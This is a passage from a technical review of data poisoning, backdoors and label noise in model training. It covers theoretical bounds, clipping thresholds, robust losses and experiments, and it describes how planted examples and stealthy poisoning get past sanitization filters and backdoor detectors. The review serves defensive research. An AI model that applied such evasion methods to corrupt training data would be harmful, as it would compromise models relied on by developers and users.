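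A developer can also reduce ε directly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call for ways to certify that each data provider is a real and distinct person. Their bound is nearly proportional to ε, so cutting the share of attackers from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lowers it about tenfold. But they doubt that vouched-for text alone would be enough. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and the world's books, many of them unreliable, have about 10 trillion, while a billion internet users writing a page a day produce 1,000 trillion in a decade. Certification also would not stop real people from posting misinformation, since it establishes only who wrote something.

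### How extra parameters can help an attacker

The number of parameters can matter even when all honest examples follow the same rule. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studies linear and logistic regression with H honest examples, P planted ones and d parameters. Instead of the mean gradient, training uses either a mean of clipped gradients or the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Hoang proves that if

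d ≥ 169(H/P)²

then an attacker can pick any parameters at all and, with high probability, plant examples that make training stop there if it arrives. With one planted example per 100 honest ones, the condition holds from 1.69 million parameters upward. Only the ratio H/P enters the formula, so collecting more data with the same share of poison doesn't help.

For linear regression, the attacker only has to draw inputs that look like everyone else's and label them with the target model's outputs. At the target parameters, these planted examples have zero loss and zero gradient. Every other gradient pulls on the geometric median with a strength of one unit, whatever its length, and the median stays at zero as long as the combined pull is no more than P, the number of planted examples. In high dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the pulls from honest examples mostly cancel.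 Hoang shows that each contributes at most 12/√d on average, where d is the number of parameters. With 1.69 million parameters this is 0.0092, so 100 honest examples have a combined pull of 0.92, and a single planted example is enough to keep the median at zero. Trimming high-loss examples would not help at the target parameters either, because the model fits the planted examples best.

The theorem assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. Real data are less evenly spread, so the relevant dimension is probably much smaller than d. The proof also needs at least 6,272·d·ln d honest examples, or about 150 billion for the model with 1.69 million parameters. With fewer honest examples, it requires at least 728√(H ln d) planted ones. For a linear model with a billion parameters and 10 billion honest examples, that is about 330 million planted examples, or 3 percent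 of the data. The theorem also does not prove that training reaches the attacker's target.

Hoang suggests that models trained on heavily attacked data should not exceed "the billions" of parameters. The argument for neural networks is informal. Hoang expects the dangerous range to start at larger sizes for these models, because their gradients do not point in random directions and an attacker may be unable to find an input that produces a desired gradient.

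The argument also suggests a defense: averaging the examples from each source before training on them, so that each honest gradient carries more signal. Hoang conjectures that with 100 examples per source, the critical number of parameters rises about a hundredfold. Attackers who control only the labels are weaker by a factor of about √d, or 1,300 in the example, which is consistent with Peng and colleagues' findings.

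### Where to set a clipping threshold

Robust methods can lose accuracy even when all the clean data comes from a single distribution. A heavy tail, where extreme values are rare but not negligible, is enough to cause this. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that the lengths of language-model gradients have such a tail, and suggest this is because most sentence completions are rare.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, first consider the case without this complication. If the training loss depends smoothly on ε, the share of bad data, then a small ε moves the best parameters by a proportional amount. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that movement. With all constants set to 1, contamination of 0.001 raises the clean loss by 0.000001. Halder and colleagues looked for another mechanism because the damage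 in their pretraining runs followed a fractional power of ε, which a smooth problem does not generally produce.

The mechanism they propose combines heavy tails with truncation. Suppose the share of clean values larger than u falls as u^(−q), and the developer clips every value at a threshold τ. Clipping causes two errors:

- Cutting back correct extreme values shifts the estimate by about τ^(−β), where β = q − 1.
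- Planted values just inside the threshold shift it by about ετ^γ, where γ = 1 if their pull is proportional to their size.

A low threshold τ discards too much of the correct tail, and a high one admits too much poison. The two errors are equal at τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), where each is ε^(β/(β+γ)). The excess risk (the rise in clean loss) is then of order ε^(2β/(β+γ)).

For a tail exponent of q = 3, β is 2 and γ is 1. If ε is 0.001, the errors balance at a threshold of 10, where each is 0.01. The excess risk is therefore around 0.0001, a hundred times the smooth figure. The table shows other thresholds in the worst case, where the two errors add up.

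| Threshold | Error from clipping correct data | Error from poison | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The best threshold in this example is 10. The share of clean values beyond it is 10^(−3), which equals the contamination fraction, so the threshold clips one clean value for every planted one.

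A developer must know both ε and the tail exponent to find it. If the data contain no poison, a threshold of 10 still gives an excess risk of 0.0001. If ε is really 0.01, the poison error at that threshold is 0.1, and the excess risk is about 0.012 instead of the 0.008 that a threshold of 5 would give. A stronger attacker also contributes to the hundredfold gap between the smooth and heavy-tailed cases. The smooth result assumes bad data of a fixed kind, while the heavy-tailed result assumes an attacker who knows the threshold and plants larger values when it is higher.

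A cleverer method than clipping would not estimate a mean much better. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, consider an adversary who can alter a share ε of the sample and pulls the largest values back to a cutoff. The altered sample looks exactly like an unaltered one from a distribution with no values beyond the cutoff, so no estimator can recover the tail's contribution to the mean. They prove that a version of the trimmed mean essentially matches this limit. If the data are known only to have finite variance, the unavoidable error can be of order √ε standard deviations, or about 0.03 at ε = 0.001. For thin-tailed data, the trimmed mean reduces the error to order ε√log(1/ε), or about 0.003.

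In cases in between, the error scales as ε^(1 − 1/p), where p is the number of finite moments, which is larger for thinner tails. *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression* (2023) proves this rate for trimmed means, with the best possible dependence on ε. A tail exponent of 3 corresponds to p just under 3 and an error of about 0.01, the same as in the example from Halder and colleagues.

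### Why the best threshold depends on the amount of data

In the calculation so far, the poison spreads thinly over everything the model learns. Halder and colleagues also solve a regression model where the poison doesn't have to spread this way. In that model, each training example carries information about only one of the d parameters, chosen at random, so the result depends on how many examples each parameter gets.

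If each parameter gets many examples, all of them receive some poison, but clean data dilutes it. At a threshold of 10 and ε = 0.001, each parameter is off by about 0.01, for a squared error of 0.0001. If each parameter gets only a few examples, most parameters receive no poison, but a planted example that reaches one has little clean data to outweigh it. Roughly one parameter in a thousand is then off by about 10, so the average squared error is 0.1.

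With few examples per parameter, the excess risk is τ^(−q) + ετ², again with constants set to 1, so the best threshold is of order ε^(−1/(q+2)) instead of ε^(−1/q). For q = 3 and ε = 0.001, the threshold is about 4 instead of 10.

| Examples per parameter | Excess risk | At threshold 4 | At threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | (τ^(−2) + ετ)² | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| A fixed, limited number | τ^(−3) + ετ² | 0.03 | 0.1 |

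Using the wrong formula to choose the threshold makes the excess risk about 3 times larger than necessary in one setting and 11 times in the other. The two limits do not commute. The excess risk is of order ε^(2 − 2/q) if the ratio of parameters to examples goes to zero before ε does, and of order ε^(q/(q+2)) if the ratio stays fixed as ε goes to zero. Simulations of the model matched both exponents for q between 1.5 and 4.

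For a language model, it is hard to know which formula applies. Halder and colleagues expect the formula for plentiful data to hold only when ε is at least about as large as the ratio of parameters to examples. A model with a billion parameters trained on 10 billion documents has a ratio of 0.1, so ε would have to be at least about 10 percent. Counting the 10 trillion tokens in those documents as separate examples lowers the requirement to about 0.01 percent. The actual requirement is presumably somewhere in between. They describe the link from their model to real pretraining as a hypothesis, in which nothing is clipped and the limited length of training takes the place of the threshold.

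### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

All these bounds concern average error or distance from the honest mean, and neither is a good measure of whether a model has a backdoor. Defenses against backdoors face a separate limit. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, without changing the labels. The trained classifier then tended to label any photograph with an added hat as a cat. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball", even though nobody had planted that trigger.

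They argue that no method can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. Their own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that one more training example containing it changes the model's predictions on similar examples the most. The detector worked against a range of standard attacks. But they give images of a rare dog breed as an example of a strong natural feature, so a detector like this could also remove correct but rare examples. Work by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman suggests that accurate models may need to memorize such examples.

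Other detectors measure how sharply a model's loss curves as the input changes. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) shows, in a kernel regression model that stands in for a very wide neural network, that the curvature an attack adds can vanish while the attack still works. If the planted examples lie at distance r from the triggered input, and the model treats inputs within a distance of about 1 as similar, the added curvature is r² times the square of the attack's effect. At r = 0.1, that is only 1 percent of the squared effect. Granziol proposes penalizing the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input. This provably weakens such attacks but also provably reduces the model's ability to fit data, and in tests on small images, stronger penalties always lowered accuracy.

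No theorem yet shows how much of this worst-case damage an attacker of ordinary skill could do to a deep network trained on text, or how much of it a robust loss would prevent, so only experiments can answer these questions.

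## Tests on small models with wrong labels and planted examples

Most of the early experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels wide, in ten classes such as horses and trucks. Researchers changed some of the training labels, trained one network with a defense and one without, and compared their accuracy on test photographs with correct labels. Nearly all of these tests date from 2018 to 2023. The image networks had at most tens of millions of parameters and started from random weights, so the results are only of historical interest for foundation models.

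### Wrong labels in photographs

The table gives test accuracy in percent when the wrong labels are random. Each defense has its own network and training schedule, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Defense | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | With the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative trimming (Shen and Sanghavi) | 10% | 86.1 | 90.3 |
| | 30% | 73.6 | 88.2 |
| | 50% | 64.7 | 82.5 |
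| | 70% | 49.6 | 64.7 |
| Generalized cross-entropy (Zhang and Sabuncu) | 20% | 87.0 | 89.8 |
| | 40% | 81.9 | 87.1 |
| | 60% | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| | 80% | 53.8 | 64.1 |

Shen and Sanghavi also trained on the correctly labeled examples alone, which is the best that any filter could achieve. With half the labels wrong, accuracy was 89.3 percent, so trimming recovered nearly three quarters of the lost accuracy. With 70 percent wrong, it recovered about two fifths. But they knew the true share of correctly labeled examples and kept 5 percentage points less than that. When they kept 15 points less in a test on handwritten digits with 70 percent wrong labels, accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 81 percent without trimming.

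They also trained an image generator on a mixture of 80 percent handwritten digits and 20 percent pictures of clothing. After five rounds of trimming, the generator drew only digits. The clothing pictures counted as bad data in this test only because they were in the minority.

Generalized cross-entropy is Zhang and Sabuncu's name for the loss (1 − p^q)/q, here with q = 0.7. Ordinary training does fairly well in their rows partly because they report each network at the point where its accuracy on held-out examples peaked. A network first learns patterns that hold for most examples and only later memorizes individual wrong labels, so stopping early is a defense. In a separate test, they trained a shallower network with 40 percent wrong labels and measured its accuracy after 100 passes through the data, when it was well into memorizing those labels. Generalized cross-entropy scored 64.8 percent,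 barely above NLL's 62.4 percent. The truncated version, which ignores examples with a probability below 0.5, scored 79.1 percent.

Errors between similar classes are harder to resist. Zhang and Sabuncu relabeled some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swapped some cats and dogs. At an error rate of 40 percent in these classes, generalized cross-entropy scored 76.7 percent, worse than NLL at 80.1. The truncated version scored 82.3. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that the network becomes confident in the wrong labels because the classes look alike, and a loss that discounts improbable labels can't help with those labels.

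Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction*, limit the logits rather than change the loss function. If the logit vector is longer than a threshold, they shorten it without changing its direction, which keeps the predicted class the same but puts an upper bound on the loss. They tested this logit clipping on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of wrong labels.

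| Kind of error | NLL | NLL with logit clipping | Generalized cross-entropy | The same with logit clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 86.7 | 91.6 | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| Random, 50% | 70.9 | 84.4 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| Similar classes, 40% | 78.3 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 |
| Dependent on the image, 40% | 68.3 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| Real mistakes by human annotators | 72.9 | 82.1 | 81.4 | 82.4 |

Logit clipping improves NLL against every kind of label error in the table, including real human mistakes. It adds little to generalized cross-entropy, except when similar classes are confused.

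The method would need a much looser limit on the logits in a language model. If every logit has to lie between −2 and 2, the loss of a ten-class classifier can range from 0.15 to 6.2, which is wide enough for the classifier to learn. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the loss could never fall below 7.5, because even the best prediction the limit allows would give the correct token a probability of only about 0.0005.

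### Why ordinary gradient clipping is a weak defense

Developers of large models already use gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length. They normally use global clipping, which applies this limit to the average gradient of a whole batch, mainly to keep training stable. Per-example clipping applies it to each example's gradient before averaging. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that clipping does not in general protect against wrong labels, even though it limits how far the model can move in one step.

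Their proof concerns a two-class linear classifier trained on one example at a time. The gradient is then the slope of the loss multiplied by the input, so if all inputs have about the same length, clipping the gradient amounts to capping the slope. With a cap of 0.27, for instance, the slope is 0.27 for every example whose label has a predicted probability below 0.73. This is Huber's loss adapted to classification. A mislabeled example whose label has a very low predicted probability still influences the update as much as a correctly labeled example that the model barely classifies correctly.

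On some data, capping the slope of the loss fails completely. *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* (Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy, 2021) repeated a test with a quarter of the points near (1, 0), a quarter near (1/24, 5/24) and half near (1/24, −1/24). Half the points in each group are reflected through the origin and belong to the opposite class, so the sign of the first coordinate separates the classes perfectly. Then 20 percent of the labels were flipped. A large weight on the first coordinate would give the mislabeled points near (1, 0) a high loss, so training keeps that weight small. The points near (1/24, 5/24) then tilt the boundary so far that the group near (1/24, −1/24), half the data, ends up on the wrong side. The classifier did no better than chance, with or without the cap.

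Menon and colleagues propose clipping the gradient with respect to the predicted probability p instead. Under NLL this gradient is −1/p. If τ is the cap on its size, the loss becomes

−log p when p > 1/τ, and 1 + log τ − τp otherwise

Below the threshold, the pull on the logit is τp(1 − p), which goes to zero as p does.

| Probability of the given label | Pull under NLL | Slope capped at 0.27 | Clipped at the probability, τ = 10 |
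|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The new loss is redescending, like Tukey's, and Menon and colleagues prove that random label noise can do only limited damage to it. In the test with 20 percent flipped labels, classifiers trained with it separated the classes perfectly every time.

Another of their tests uses extreme inputs. The dataset has 10,000 numbers in two classes, centered at +1 and −1, plus 50 outliers near ±200 with the wrong labels. With logistic loss, the two-class form of NLL, the best slope for the classifier is zero, because the gradients from 50 outliers of size 200 cancel those from 10,000 points of size 1. Capping the slope of the loss shrinks both sets of gradients equally and leaves the best slope at zero, whereas clipping at the probability makes the outliers nearly irrelevant.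 Per-example clipping of the whole gradient would also help here, since it would remove the factor of 200 that comes from the input, so the negative result is about wrong labels on ordinary inputs.

### A replication with a different result

The tests on photographs used global clipping with a maximum length of 0.1. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Study and data | Wrong labels | NLL | Global clipping | Clipping at the probability |
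|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 40% | 61.4 | 56.7 | 83.6 |
| | 60% | 40.6 | 44.2 | 72.2 |
| Mizrahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 40% | 67.8 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
| | 60% | 44.0 | 67.6 | 73.2 |
| Menon and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 40% | 29.9 | 14.7 | 44.4 |
| Mizrahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 40% | 45.8 | 16.2 | 43.1 |

In the replication, global clipping helped on CIFAR-10, especially at 60 percent label noise. But it lowered accuracy on clean data, from 95.8 to 89.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 75.4 to 23.5 percent on CIFAR-100. A limit this strict probably slows all learning, including memorization of wrong labels, which would help on an easy problem but do severe damage on a hard one. Mizrahi and colleagues think the replication's results probably differ from the original's because of the exact network used.

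Clipping at the probability also depends on its threshold. On CIFAR-100, a cap of τ = 10 did worse than plain NLL in the replication, but a cap of 50 matched NLL on clean data and beat it by 3 points at 40 percent noise. The lower cap probably causes the slow start typical of redescending losses. With 100 classes, the starting pull is about 0.1 with a cap of 10 and 0.5 with a cap of 50. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, keeping a starting pull of 0.5 would require a cap of about 50,000, which would discount only tokens with a probability below 0.00002.

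One response is to let the threshold change during training. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) fits two bell curves to the losses in each batch, treats the curve with lower losses as the clean examples, and sets the threshold to hold the ratio of noisy to clean gradients near a chosen value. On CIFAR-10 with errors that depend on the image, this raised accuracy from 44.2 percent with a fixed threshold to 78.3 percent. With 50 percent random errors, it made almost no difference (84.6 and 85.2 percent). *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (2023) uses a simpler method, setting the threshold at a quantile of the gradient lengths. In linear regression, this method trained quickly and reached good final accuracy. A constant threshold was robust but slow, and corrupted data strongly affected estimates based on Huber's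 loss.

### Clipping when training uses no gradients

More recent evidence is more favorable to clipping. Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Zeroth-order training saves memory by not computing gradients. Instead, it moves all the parameters slightly forward and backward along a random direction, measures how each example's loss changes, and takes a step along that direction based on the average change. The clipped version limits each example's measured change before averaging.

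When 30 percent of the training labels were deliberately wrong, the clipped model scored 73.7 percent and the unclipped model scored 68.1 percent. The advantage lasted up to about 40 percent wrong labels and disappeared at 50 percent, where the method clipped correctly labeled examples about as much as mislabeled ones. Even with the original labels, clipping raised accuracy from 80.9 percent to about 83 percent.

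This doesn't contradict Menon and colleagues, who proved only that clipping fails on some data. They note that real data may be more benign than their example. RoBERTa also starts with much knowledge about language, so it can fit most correct labels easily, and the wrong ones stand out. Gollapudi and colleagues found that the deliberately mislabeled examples had larger gradient estimates and that the method clipped them more often.

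Clipping each example separately, as they did, also matters. In a batch of 64 with 30 percent wrong labels, about 19 examples are wrong. Global clipping shortens the average gradient of all 64 but leaves the wrong examples' share of it unchanged. Per-example clipping reduces that share when the wrong examples have longer gradients. On average, the clipped method multiplies a gradient of length g by 2Φ(c/g) − 1, where c is the limit and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With c = 50, a gradient of length 10 keeps nearly all of its length and one of length 1,000 is cut to about 40, so a gradient 100 times as long contributes only about four times as much. Clipping the batch average instead gave 81.1 percent with the original labels, about the same as no clipping.

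Part of clipping's benefit is specific to zeroth-order training, where it also reduces the noise from the random directions and allows larger steps. With ordinary gradients and the original labels, RoBERTa scored 87.8 percent without clipping, 88.2 percent with per-example clipping and 88.6 percent with global clipping, in one run each. Even without clipping, ordinary training scored higher than the best zeroth-order result.

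The clipped models were also overconfident. The typical gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points, compared with 2 for the unclipped model. Gollapudi and colleagues attribute this to the method clipping ambiguous examples along with mislabeled ones. The loss on ambiguous examples normally penalizes overconfidence.

### Planted examples in email, drug and image data

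Unlike accidental errors, planted examples can be designed to work together. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their Sever filter, which removes examples whose gradients share an unusual direction, against strong attacks from earlier work. They used a spam classifier trained on emails from the company Enron and a linear model for drug design that predicts how strongly a chemical affects a protein.

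| Test | Planted share | Clean data | Sever | Other defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, error rate | 1% | 3% | 7.4% | 13.4% to 20.5% |
| Drug design, mean squared error | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |

Sever removed 58 percent of the extra error left by the best alternative on the spam data and 32 percent on the drug data. Even with Sever, planting 1 percent of the emails more than doubled the spam filter's error rate. The attacker in these tests could add examples but not remove good ones.

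Sever's tests measure general accuracy, whereas Shen and Sanghavi tested trimming against a backdoor in CIFAR-10. They put a small X or L on 250 photographs from other classes and labeled them all as one target class. After ordinary training, the network assigned 96 to 98 percent of marked test photographs to the target class. With trimming, this fell to between 0.1 and 1.3 percent, and accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. The method kept 98 percent of the data, so it dropped about 1,000 photographs, at least 750 of them unmarked.

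### Do bad examples have a high loss?

Trimming can work only if the bad examples have a higher loss than most good ones. Shen and Sanghavi found this early in training for random errors, systematic errors and the backdoor. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found instead that networks learn backdoored examples faster than clean ones. It attributes the earlier finding to Shen and Sanghavi having tested only simple BadNets attacks, in which the trigger is a small fixed mark.

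Both findings can be right. In a linear classifier that starts from zero, one training step changes the score of inputs with a given feature in proportion to the share of examples that have it times the square of the feature's size. A CIFAR-10 class makes up 10 percent of the data, while 250 marked photographs make up 0.5 percent. The classifier would therefore learn the mark as fast as the class only if the mark were about 4.5 times as large as the class's own features. If the attacker plants 10 percent, a mark of equal size is enough. Deep networks are not linear, but the mark's frequency and size should matter there too. Planted examples keep a high loss for a while if the mark is rare and faint, but they are the easiest examples in the data if it is common or conspicuous.

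The loss on a planted example also depends on its label. A marked horse labeled "bird" still looks like a horse, so the loss stays high until the mark affects the model's prediction more than the rest of the picture does. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats that were correctly labeled. Nothing in those pictures contradicts the label, so there is no reason to expect a high loss at any stage.

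Even with wrong labels, the difference in loss between correct and mislabeled examples doesn't last, because a large network eventually memorizes both. Shen and Sanghavi therefore used short training runs before choosing which examples to keep, and report that their defense against the backdoor performed poorly without the short runs. Memorization may be less of a problem for a language model that sees most documents only once, but such training also has no second pass in which to use the losses measured in the first.

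Planted data can have a low loss even in a simple linear model, which can't memorize every example. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks that got past filters based on training loss, distance to neighboring examples and singular value decomposition. One method was to place planted points close together. Ten nearly identical planted emails affect the model like one email with ten times the weight, so the model shifts to fit them and their loss falls. Each also has nine close neighbors, so a filter that looks for isolated points doesn't remove them. Random mistakes are scattered and push the model in different directions, so it can't fit them in this way.

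Sever scores gradients instead of losses, but this may not help with deep networks. If a network has fully learned a backdoor and gives the planted labels a probability of 0.999, the planted examples' gradients at the logits have a size of only 0.001, which leaves Sever little to detect. The linear models in the spam and drug tests could not fit all their data that closely.

The choice of attack strongly affects how good a defense looks. Koh and colleagues found that many older attacks, designed without any defense in mind, failed against the same filters that their own attacks evaded. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, show that an attacker doesn't need to know which defense is in use. They made planted points less conspicuous in general, which reduced the damage each one did, and got past existing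 defenses for both linear models and neural networks. Some of the defended models did worse than undefended ones. They propose a filter that accounts for the model's uncertainty about each prediction, which did better than earlier defenses when the planted points were inconspicuous and numerous. With most of the earlier defenses, a wrong estimate of the share of planted points can also reduce accuracy, even when the data are clean.

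## Fine-tuning tests with losses that discount unlikely tokens

Redescending losses are more practical for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, because a pretrained model already gives many correct tokens a high probability. Since 2025, researchers have proposed many such losses for fine-tuning, mostly to help models generalize rather than to resist bad data.

### How the losses weight each token

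The simplest of these losses use the generalized cross-entropy formula, (1 − p^α)/α, where p is the probability the model gives the target token. The gradient with respect to that token's logit has magnitude p^α(1 − p). For a token with probability 0.01, this is 0.99 under NLL and 0.0099 at α = 1. For a token with probability 0.9, it is 0.1 under NLL and 0.09 at α = 1. The unlikely token's gradient is therefore about ten times as large as the likely token's under NLL, but only about a ninth as large at α = 1.

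Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at the same weighting from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They rewrite the gradient of supervised fine-tuning as if the model had sampled its answers. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the example, and the formula multiplies that reward by 1/p to make up for how rarely the model would write that answer. They blame the 1/p factor for poor generalization, and their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by p.

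DFT changes the balance between likely and unlikely tokens. The factor 1/p doesn't make the gradient on an unlikely token's logit explode, because the model would sample that token only with probability p.

DFT treats the weight p as a constant when it computes the gradient, which makes the pull p(1 − p), the same as at α = 1. If the weight were not held constant, the loss would be −p log p, which shrinks to zero as p does, and training would push any token with a probability below 0.37 further down. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the general rule that a weight not treated as a constant adds a second term to the gradient.

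Hard thresholding keeps NLL for tokens with a probability above a cutoff, such as 0.2, and ignores the rest, much as Zhang and Sabuncu's truncated loss ignores unlikely labels on photographs. If a worked solution has one bad line, training then skips only the tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) reduces the weight of both unlikely tokens and those the model already predicts confidently, using a bell-shaped function of the gap between the target token's logit and that of its strongest competitor. The older focal loss, by contrast, gives extra weight to tokens with a low probability.

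### Results depend on what the base model already knows

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. Each model's average score over five benchmarks was higher with DFT than with NLL, by 1.4 to 13.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues then ran a broader comparison, with 8 base models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains, and found that the advantage can disappear or reverse.

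They sorted tasks by the average probability the base model gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. This average was about 0.8 for mathematics, between 0.5 and 0.6 for medical reasoning, and between 0.01 and 0.07 for puzzles in which the model must read a word drawn in large letters made of text characters. The table gives average scores in percent. Li and colleagues tested the threshold only on mathematics.

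| Task | Base model | Before fine-tuning | NLL | α = 1 | NLL, only p ≥ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 | 38.16 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 | 10.33 |
| Coding | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63.6 | 74.7 | 77.8 | |
| Medical reasoning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 | |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 | |
| Questions in seven low-resource languages | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 | |
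| | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 | |
| Text puzzles, exact answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 | |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 1.34 | 0.00 | |

On the puzzles, training with the bounded loss made the model worse. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.92 for partial similarity to the right answer before fine-tuning, 82.48 after training with NLL, and 10.15 after training with the bounded loss at α = 1. When Li and colleagues varied α, the best value for the puzzles was 0.1, the closest to NLL they tried. In mathematics, accuracy peaked near α = 1 and stayed about level up to 10.

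The reversal occurs because these losses weight tokens according to the model's own predictions. If the model knows the subject, an unlikely token is often a mistake or an arbitrary choice of words, so ignoring it does little harm. If the subject is new to the model, the correct tokens are unlikely too. At a probability of 0.01, the loss at α = 1 reduces the gradient from a false answer and from a new fact by the same factor of 100.

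Li and colleagues also give a theorem comparing how fast two losses raise the probability of the true token at the very start of training. For a strong base model, the bounded loss is faster only if the share of wrong tokens in the data exceeds some threshold. This makes sense because NLL has a larger gradient on every correct token, so a bounded loss with the same step size can be faster only by having a smaller gradient on wrong ones. The theorem relies on strong simplifications, including that each context has a single true continuation.

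In a test of general instruction-following, an automatic judge preferred the α = 1 model's answers to the NLL model's 41.0 percent of the time at 3 billion parameters, 49.6 percent at 7 billion and 57.5 percent at 14 billion. Li and colleagues attribute the trend to the larger models' greater knowledge. But they also lowered the learning rate 50-fold between the smallest and the largest model, which could explain part of the trend.

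*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the general pattern with synthetic data. DFT had a smaller gap between training and test performance and could beat NLL when the data were too difficult for the number of examples, but its ability to fit highly complex data was limited.

### Sharpening as an explanation for the gains

A large gain in mathematics doesn't show that the loss rejected errors. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the 10 percent of tokens that it already found most probable, and this worked much better than training on all tokens with NLL. The model can't learn much mathematics from tokens it already predicts almost perfectly, but training on them can make it more confident.

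Greater confidence alone could raise the mathematics scores, because Li and colleagues sampled those answers at temperature 1, where the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. If each token in a 500-token solution carries a 0.1 percent risk of a fatal error, the model has a 61 percent chance of avoiding one. If a sharper distribution cuts the risk to 0.02 percent, that chance rises to 90 percent without any new knowledge. For medicine and the puzzles, they used temperature 0, where the model always outputs its most probable token, so extra confidence in that token has no effect. The difference in sampling may therefore explain some of the contrast between mathematics and medicine.

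Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, worked out where the sharpening leads. Suppose each round of DFT reaches the best fit for its current weights, and the next round takes its weights from the new model. After k rounds, the probability of a token v in a given context is proportional to

p₀(v) · d(v)^k

where p₀ is the base model's probability and d is the token's share of the training data. With the 60–40 split between "the" and "a" from the earlier example, and a base model that starts at 50–50, ten rounds bring "the" to 98 percent. In the limit, the most common token takes all the probability, as it does under absolute error. Real training takes small steps instead of reaching the best fit each time, but Hu and colleagues saw the same tendency in practice. DFT quickly became more confident than NLL and also moved further from the base model, even though its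 weights favor what the base model already predicts.

In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) describe this as a self-reinforcing loop. They grouped tokens by their initial probability and followed each group during DFT. The tokens with the highest initial probabilities rose to near certainty, while those with the lowest fell toward zero. Taking the token weights from a frozen copy of the base model breaks the loop. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this change alone raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts by 14.76 percentage points.

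With frozen weights, the best fit is proportional to d(v) · p₀(v), so the base model's probabilities influence the result as much as the data does. Suppose 10 percent of the answers to some question are wrong, all in the same way. A model trained with NLL would learn to give the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. If the base model gives that answer a probability of 5 percent, frozen weights reduce its final share to 0.6 percent. But if the base model already gives it a probability of 90 percent, its final share is 50 percent, five times its share under NLL.

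A small medical test by Wang, Salzmann and colleagues also shows how much unlikely tokens can matter. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 exam questions, using the frozen model to select tokens. Accuracy was 35.68 percent after training on the less probable half of the tokens, 33.37 percent after training on all tokens, and 30.59 percent after training on the more probable half. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 31.40 percent, slightly higher than after training on the more probable half.

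### Using entropy to tell errors from new knowledge

Several methods from 2026 use the model's whole predicted distribution as well as the probability of the target token. They usually summarize the distribution by its entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. An unlikely target may be something the model has yet to learn if entropy is high, but it contradicts a confident prediction if entropy is low.

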